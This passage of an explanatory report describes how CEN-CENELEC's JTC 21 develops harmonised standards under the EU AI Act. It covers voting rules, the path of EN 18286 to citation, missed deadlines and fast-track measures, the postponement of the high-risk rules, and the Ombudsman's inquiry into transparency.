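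If a draft passes among all members but fails among Blue-type members, CEN's Technical Board discusses it. If the Board cannot reach consensus, its Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. The five members outside the EU and EEA, which include the British and Swiss standards bodies, can therefore force a discussion but cannot get a requested standard adopted if the rest oppose it. They can still influence the text through their experts and comments.

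JTC 21 makes many other decisions by simple majority, with one vote per country regardless of population. These include transferring a project between CEN and CENELEC and skipping the Formal Vote when the rules allow it. A small country has as much say as Germany in these decisions, but much less in the vote on the standard itself.

### Shorter ballots from late 2026

CEN and CENELEC are shortening the procedure for all their committees. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the first changes are planned for the last quarter of 2026 and cut both the ballot on a new work item and the Formal Vote from eight weeks to four. A committee's leaders can still extend the work item ballot to eight weeks. Enquiries can open with only the English text, while translators work on the French and German versions.

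By a rough count, these changes save about three months between approval of a project and publication. They also apply to existing drafts that reach the relevant stage after the change, so JTC 21's unfinished standards can benefit.

In the first quarter of 2027, working groups will also be able to start drafting while the ballot on the proposal is still open. Standards will by default be published straight after a successful Enquiry, with a Formal Vote only if the committee makes technical changes. This may save less time for AI standards than for others, because the subject is new and contested, and a committee that receives serious criticism at Enquiry will usually need to change the text.

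### Assessment by the Commission

Consultants working on the Commission's behalf, known as HAS consultants, assess drafts of harmonised standards against the legal requirements while the committee can still correct them. For standards developed in parallel with ISO or IEC, they make their first assessment at the committee draft stage, before the Enquiry.

The Commission makes the final decision on citation. If it declines to cite a published standard, JTC 21 could try to fix the problem with an amendment. This needs a new work item, another Enquiry and another vote, though only on the amended text.

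The request, M/613, also has a time limit. After it expires on 28 February 2027, CEN and CENELEC will have no legal framework for offering standards to the Commission. The Commission can extend it only by issuing a new request, which CEN-CENELEC warns "is not a quick exercise". A JTC 21 standard that misses the date could therefore be complete and technically sound but have no route to citation until the Commission issues a new request.

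### How EN 18286 passed through the stages

CEN opened the Enquiry on EN 18286 on 30 October 2025, seven weeks after the target date of 10 September listed in iTeh's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*.

Sources give different closing dates for the Enquiry. The law firm CMS, in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, gives 27 December 2025, while the software company Lumenova AI (2025), in an article it later updated, gives 22 January 2026. The January date is more likely because it falls exactly 12 weeks after the opening. The December date may have been a national deadline for comments, since each standards body needs time to agree on its position before voting.

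CEN held a Formal Vote on the revised text. The best evidence is a later catalogue entry, iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which records the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also dates the approval to June. If the vote lasted the standard eight weeks, it opened on 16 April.

Digital Policy Alert and Lumenova AI instead date the approval to 12 July. The two dates probably refer to different steps, with the national members finishing their vote in June and CEN ratifying the result a month later.

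CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have published the results of either vote. Its rules only require the report on a Formal Vote to go to the national members and the Technical Board. The standard's approval shows that the Formal Vote succeeded, but it does not show the margin, which countries opposed it or whether the two counts gave the same result.

National bodies began publishing the standard later in July. The British version came out on the 23rd, and BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described it as "providing presumption of conformity" with the Act. That description was premature because the Commission had not yet cited the standard.

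The Commission adopted Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 on 12 October, and the citation took effect on 14 October, just under a year after the Enquiry opened. The engineering news site Ingenieros.es reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The announcement date doesn't matter to companies, because the presumption of conformity depends on publication in the Official Journal.

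### What Annex ZA covers

Companies need to check a standard's Annex Z, the table that links its clauses to the law, to find out what a citation gives them. CEN calls it Annex ZA and CENELEC calls it Annex ZZ, and a standard that supports several EU laws has one for each law. The annex adds no requirements, and committees should list specific clauses in it instead of whole sections.

A standard does not have to cover every requirement in a law, but its annex must accurately show which ones it covers. JTC 21 cannot extend the annex's table on its own after the vote. In CEN, the Technical Board must approve any change by weighted vote.

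EN 18286 is meant to cover Article 17 of the AI Act. A row in its table could, for example, match clause 4.4 to the duty to have a strategy for complying with the Act. The Enquiry draft had no "normative references", so a provider could conform to it without following any other standard.

The draft's wording adds to the doubt about whether Article 40 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Annex ZA's title refers to the Act's "essential requirements", which the draft defines as those in Section 2 of Chapter III. That section does not include Article 17. The European Commission likewise linked the presumption to Articles 9 to 15 in recital 4 of M/613. Although the Commission has since cited EN 18286, a court could read Article 40 more narrowly.

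Under the draft of EN 18286, providers had to choose how to meet each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, using cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards or their own technical solutions. EN 18286 does not itself provide the technical means of meeting those requirements.

For example, a company that sells a hiring tool and follows EN 18286 can expect authorities to presume that its quality management system meets Article 17. The company must still show that the tool is accurate enough, that its training data are suitable and that people can oversee its decisions, and it has no such presumption on these points until the Commission cites standards that cover them.

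## Missed deadlines, faster procedures and complaints about participation

In late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only requested standard with a citation, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated that month. The rest were in development, although the Commission's deadlines of April 2025 and August 2026 had passed. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council had postponed the rules for high-risk AI, partly because the standards were late.

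### Planned and actual dates

| Plan | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 business plan, March 2022 | Standards needed by the end of 2024 | No requested standard had reached Enquiry |
| M/593, May 2023 | All standards by April 2025 | No requested standard had reached Enquiry |
| CEN-CENELEC presentation, February 2024 | Homegrown standards in 2026 | EN 18286 published in July 2026 |
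| ETUC newsletter, April 2025 | Drafts in public consultation over the summer | First Enquiry opened on 30 October 2025 |
| M/613, June 2025 | All standards by August 2026 | One published |
| JTC 21 slides, September 2025 | First standards in the second half of 2026 | EN 18286 published in July 2026 |
| Technical Boards, October 2025 | Key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026 | One published by late October |

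The deadlines were short from the start. A European standard usually takes three to five years, but the 2022 plan left less than three and M/593 less than two. In February 2024 CEN-CENELEC gave a more realistic estimate, which implied that the homegrown standards would miss the April 2025 deadline. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that "the work will extend into 2026", as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

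Kroet gives August 2025 as the due date for the standards. M/613 contains the same date, and European Parliament Research treats it as the revised deadline, which JTC 21 then missed. Kroet's article came out two months before the Commission adopted M/613, so the date may come from an earlier plan rather than a misprint. In any case, JTC 21 worked towards August 2026.

### Why the standards are late

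In the September 2025 slides for the Council of the EU, JTC 21 attributed the delays to the standards being technically complex and the first of their kind, and to the time it takes to reach consensus among so many interests. It added that the work had attracted many experts who were new to drafting standards.

There is good evidence that the workload was heavy. In late 2025 the group writing the risk management standard was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests", in which experts challenge the editor's proposed answers to comments. In March 2025 JTC 21 published advice on running meetings with many experts and a health and safety paper on managing stress from heavy workloads.

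The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. This is compatible with the committee's account, because a group with hundreds of members may have few who can write a testable requirement for a property such as robustness.

The Commission's reviews also added work. In late 2025 it listed the improvements the cybersecurity draft needed before the standard could give a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. According to ETUC, Commission officials confirmed at JTC 21's plenary that November that they would assess every requested standard before its Enquiry. The Commission's own staff do these assessments for the AI Act, using the checklist written for outside consultants. The extra step delays the Enquiry but may prevent a rejection after publication.

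Outside critics have mostly objected to who writes the standards rather than to the delay. The sharpest official criticism of the delay came from the European Commission, which told the European Ombudsman that it was "concerned" and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Commission was considering guidance for companies to use while the standards were unavailable. It had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

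### The October 2025 package

CEN and CENELEC had shortened administrative steps and added resources by September 2025. Their Technical Boards also adopted two exceptional measures at a joint meeting on 14–16 October.

The first was the small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts. Its members were to be experts already active in JTC 21. Each finished draft goes "for information and final comments" to the working group that would normally have written it, and then to Enquiry.

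The second measure allows JTC 21 to publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote is positive. The committee then keeps any Enquiry comments for the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.

CEN-CENELEC did not name the six drafts or the group's members when it announced the package. EN 18286 was almost certainly not one of the six, since its Enquiry was about to open. That left at least nine unfinished homegrown drafts as candidates.

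Several key people involved in the work opposed the decision, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). MLex described the package as a departure from the usual consensus-based process in favour of selected experts. CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the Annex III organisations, and that working groups could still comment before an Enquiry open to everyone. The Commission supported the package.

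CEN-CENELEC's reply only partly answers the objection, because experts have less influence when they comment on a nearly finished text than when they write it. The second measure also makes the Enquiry less useful for improving a draft, because a national body that broadly supports a standard but wants one clause corrected must either vote in favour and wait for the next version or vote against to get the change sooner.

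The national members rejected prEN 18286 at their first opportunity, the Enquiry that closed in January 2026. The draft failed both of CEN's tests, on the number of members in favour and on the population they represent, and attracted 1,288 comments. ETUC reported that the editor proposed a response to each comment and that the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March to discuss the disputed ones. The revised text passed a Formal Vote in June. The first requested standard was therefore published through the ordinary route, without the shortcut.

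### The stage of each draft

The table shows the last stage reported for each of the other main drafts. Most entries come from ETUC's December 2025 and February 2026 newsletters, so some drafts have probably advanced since then.

| Draft | Last reported stage |
|---|---|
| prEN 18228, risk management | Finished in December 2025 and sent to the Commission; revised scope awaiting approval in February 2026 |
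| prEN 18229, logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission in February 2026; in three separate parts by July |
| prEN 18229, accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission in February 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Rewrite under way in December 2025 |
| prEN 18283, bias, and prEN 18284, datasets | Under revision in February 2026; due at the Commission by 15 June |
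| prEN 18285, conformity assessment | New draft expected in December 2025 |
| prEN 18281 and prEN 18288, computer vision | Working drafts open for comment until 17 December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23281 and 23282, language processing | Committee drafts approved with comments by February 2026 |

Even the plans made after the October package slipped. In December 2025 JTC 21 expected to open the Enquiry on the first part of the trustworthiness framework on 23 January 2026 and on the second part on 11 February. In February the first part was still with the Commission and the second had not reached it. Portail Qualité recorded in July that the first part had since been split into three drafts, which suggests that the committee reorganised the text after the Commission had seen it.

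Request M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, which is now a serious problem. A 12-week Enquiry that opens on 7 December 2026 will end on 1 March, one day after the expiry. Any draft that has not reached Enquiry by then will almost certainly have to wait for a new request.

### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU product laws. Under a Commission proposal from November 2025, companies would have had to comply only once standards and other support were available.

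The final law sets fixed dates. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months.

Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) cites the late standards as one reason for a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also cites member states' delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Faster work by JTC 21 would therefore have removed only part of the case for postponement.

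EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its Enquiry to citation. At that pace, even with the new dates, another standard would have to open its Enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited on the day the first high-risk rules apply, which would leave companies no time to adopt it beforehand. A standard that passes its first Enquiry could move faster, especially if it skips the Formal Vote.

### Who takes part

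Small Business Standards (SBS) and ETUC started JTC 21's Task Group on Inclusiveness in January 2023. Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC leads it, and Cezara Popovici of the consumer organisation ANEC joined as co-chair in 2025. The group meets monthly, surveys the committee's members and produces a public newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN-CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

SBS, ANEC, ETUC and the environmental coalition ECOS have special rights because they meet the criteria in Annex III of the EU's standardisation regulation. They can attend technical committees as observers and send experts to any working group, with the same rights as other experts. CEN and CENELEC (2026) explained at an event for committee officers that these organisations can also comment at both the Enquiry and the Formal Vote, and submit a formal opinion that all voters can see while a ballot is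 open. But they cannot vote on the standard.

The four organisations differ in how active they are. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, SBS leads WG 2, and ETUC takes part in several groups. ECOS seems to follow the work without joining technical discussions. Other non-profit organisations also contribute, including the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. SaferAI sent representatives to the November 2025 plenary through national delegations.

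EU grants pay for much of the Annex III organisations' work. According to the Commission, the grants average €1.65 million a year for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC, but these sums cover all standardisation, not just AI. A Commission evaluation found that the organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of expertise in standardisation.

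The balance between companies and other interests is harder to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU policymaking, says that "a few large companies" dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from the Task Group's spring 2025 survey, which 146 of 195 eligible participants answered.

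The survey is inconclusive. ETUC acknowledges that the respondents may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 respondents came from outside industry, the share from outside industry would be only 38% in the extreme case that everyone who did not answer worked for a company. The "independent" category is also uncertain, because it could include consultants with corporate clients. Nor does a headcount show who writes the most text or attends the most meetings, and a large company can pay staff to do both.

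Outsiders cannot easily check the figures. CEN-CENELEC's online platform lists the committee's members, but the only affiliation it gives is the national standards body that appointed them. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

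Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of WG 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

The complaint argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to see how they are made. It asked the Commission to:

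- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their interests and clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, she questioned the Commission about its role in monitoring the standards and asked to inspect its documents (Anjinho, 2025).

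The Commission's main legal argument, in its reply of February 2026, was that the EU Court of Justice's 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. The judgment found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law, and the Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only after it is cited. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.

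The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and this requirement would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but it does not justify keeping experts' employers secret, because CEN-CENELEC could publish affiliations without excluding anyone.

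The Commission claimed that it did not hold the documents, although five AI Office officials can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform. Its position seems to depend on a distinction between being able to read a document and holding it.

In its defence, CEN-CENELEC said it had gone beyond its usual practice by giving JTC 21 a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter. It also pointed to the public Enquiry. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work, so outsiders normally see a text only once it is ready for Enquiry.

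Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

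In her decision of 25 November, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho also noted its efforts to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

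The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasised that request. The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission does not run CEN or CENELEC, but it can put pressure on them through the terms of its requests and its funding, or propose changes to the law. In October 2026, before the decision, the Commission proposed changes to speed up the European standardisation system and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).
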